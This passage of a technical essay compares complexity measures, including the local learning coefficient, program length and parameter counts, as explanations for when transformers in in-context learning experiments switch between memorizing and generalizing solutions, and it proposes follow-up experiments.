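| Parameter count, balls and urns | memorizing is simpler up to m + 1 urns | gap grows in proportion to the pool |

For small pools, the LLC predicts that training never favors ridge regression. Program length predicts that ridge regression has a small initial advantage that disappears almost immediately. With four tasks and the same assumptions as before, the complexity gap is about 11 nats. The ideal memorizing solution gains more than that on a single sequence in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues. Even if training used only 1% of the evidence, fewer than 100 sequences would close the gap, and each training step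 used 1,024.

Their regression results therefore can't determine which ranking is right. With pools of one, two and four tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest within the first 40 steps. With six tasks, it was lowest at step 1,360. A gradual change could also produce this jump, so it may not mark the point where memorizing becomes more complex than ridge regression. The loss on new tasks can dip later in training at every pool size, and the step with the lowest loss jumps as soon as the dip goes below the loss at the start.

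The choice of complexity measure affects which solution is favored when the pool is small and the two solutions have nearly equal losses, as in the 16-dimensional classification conditions. Without the correction, program length favored the wrong solution in those conditions, while a measure that ranks memorizing as simpler in small pools would have favored the right one. Estimating the LLC of transformers trained on those conditions would test whether the LLC ranks memorizing as simpler there.

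The parameter count also fits what happens in small pools of urns. Cagnetta and Christensen predict that the generalizing solution appears first only if

D ≫ m/(2G)

where G is the generalizing solution's average gain over guessing all types equally. With 64 types, G can't exceed about 0.415 nats, so the pool must be much larger than 77 urns. With 32 urns, their transformer matched the memorizing solution and did worse than uniform guessing on new urns. With 8,192, it followed the generalizing solution. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that the argument behind the m² count applies to trained transformers.

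In large pools, the measures differ mainly in how they explain delay. When a very large pool quadruples in size, the memorizing program becomes almost four times as long, so program length implies a later switch even if the loss gap stays the same. With an LLC that levels off, the same loss gap would not imply a later switch.

Neither measure predicts that transformers will stop switching to the memorizing solution at a finite pool size. Carroll and colleagues saw no switch in pools of 362 tasks or more, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers in pools of similar size were still moving toward memorizing. With 256 and 512 regression tasks, the relative distance kept rising throughout 100,000 updates. The transformers approached both solutions, but the memorizing one faster.

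The learning rate may partly explain why some switches never finish. When Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers at a constant rate, the models often stopped partway between the two solutions. Gradually lowering the rate did not reliably fix this. On regression, it worked with a warm-up of 500 updates but not with 5,000. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate for the first third of training and then kept it constant, so repeating their runs on the largest pools with a falling rate could show whether the missing switches were only unfinished.

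### Ideal solutions and their cost in a transformer

Wurgaft and colleagues prefer program length because it gives a value for the ideal solutions themselves. This let them calculate the complexity gap for every pool size and predict the whole course of training. They describe the analysis by Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, as only qualitative.

But they also say that a crucial limitation is their assumption of a simple relation between a program's length and how complex it is for a transformer to implement. They suggest improving this with measures of how many effective parameters a network uses to implement a solution, such as the LLC. The LLC depends on architecture, which makes it hard to calculate for an ideal solution, but this could be an advantage here because it might explain why wider transformers memorize more.

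Researchers could train transformers of several widths to implement each solution and measure the gap in local learning coefficient (LLC) between the solutions. If the gap shrinks with width as much as the fitted complexity term does, the LLC could replace the separately fitted β. Otherwise, the change in β probably reflects something else, such as wider transformers learning to memorize faster.
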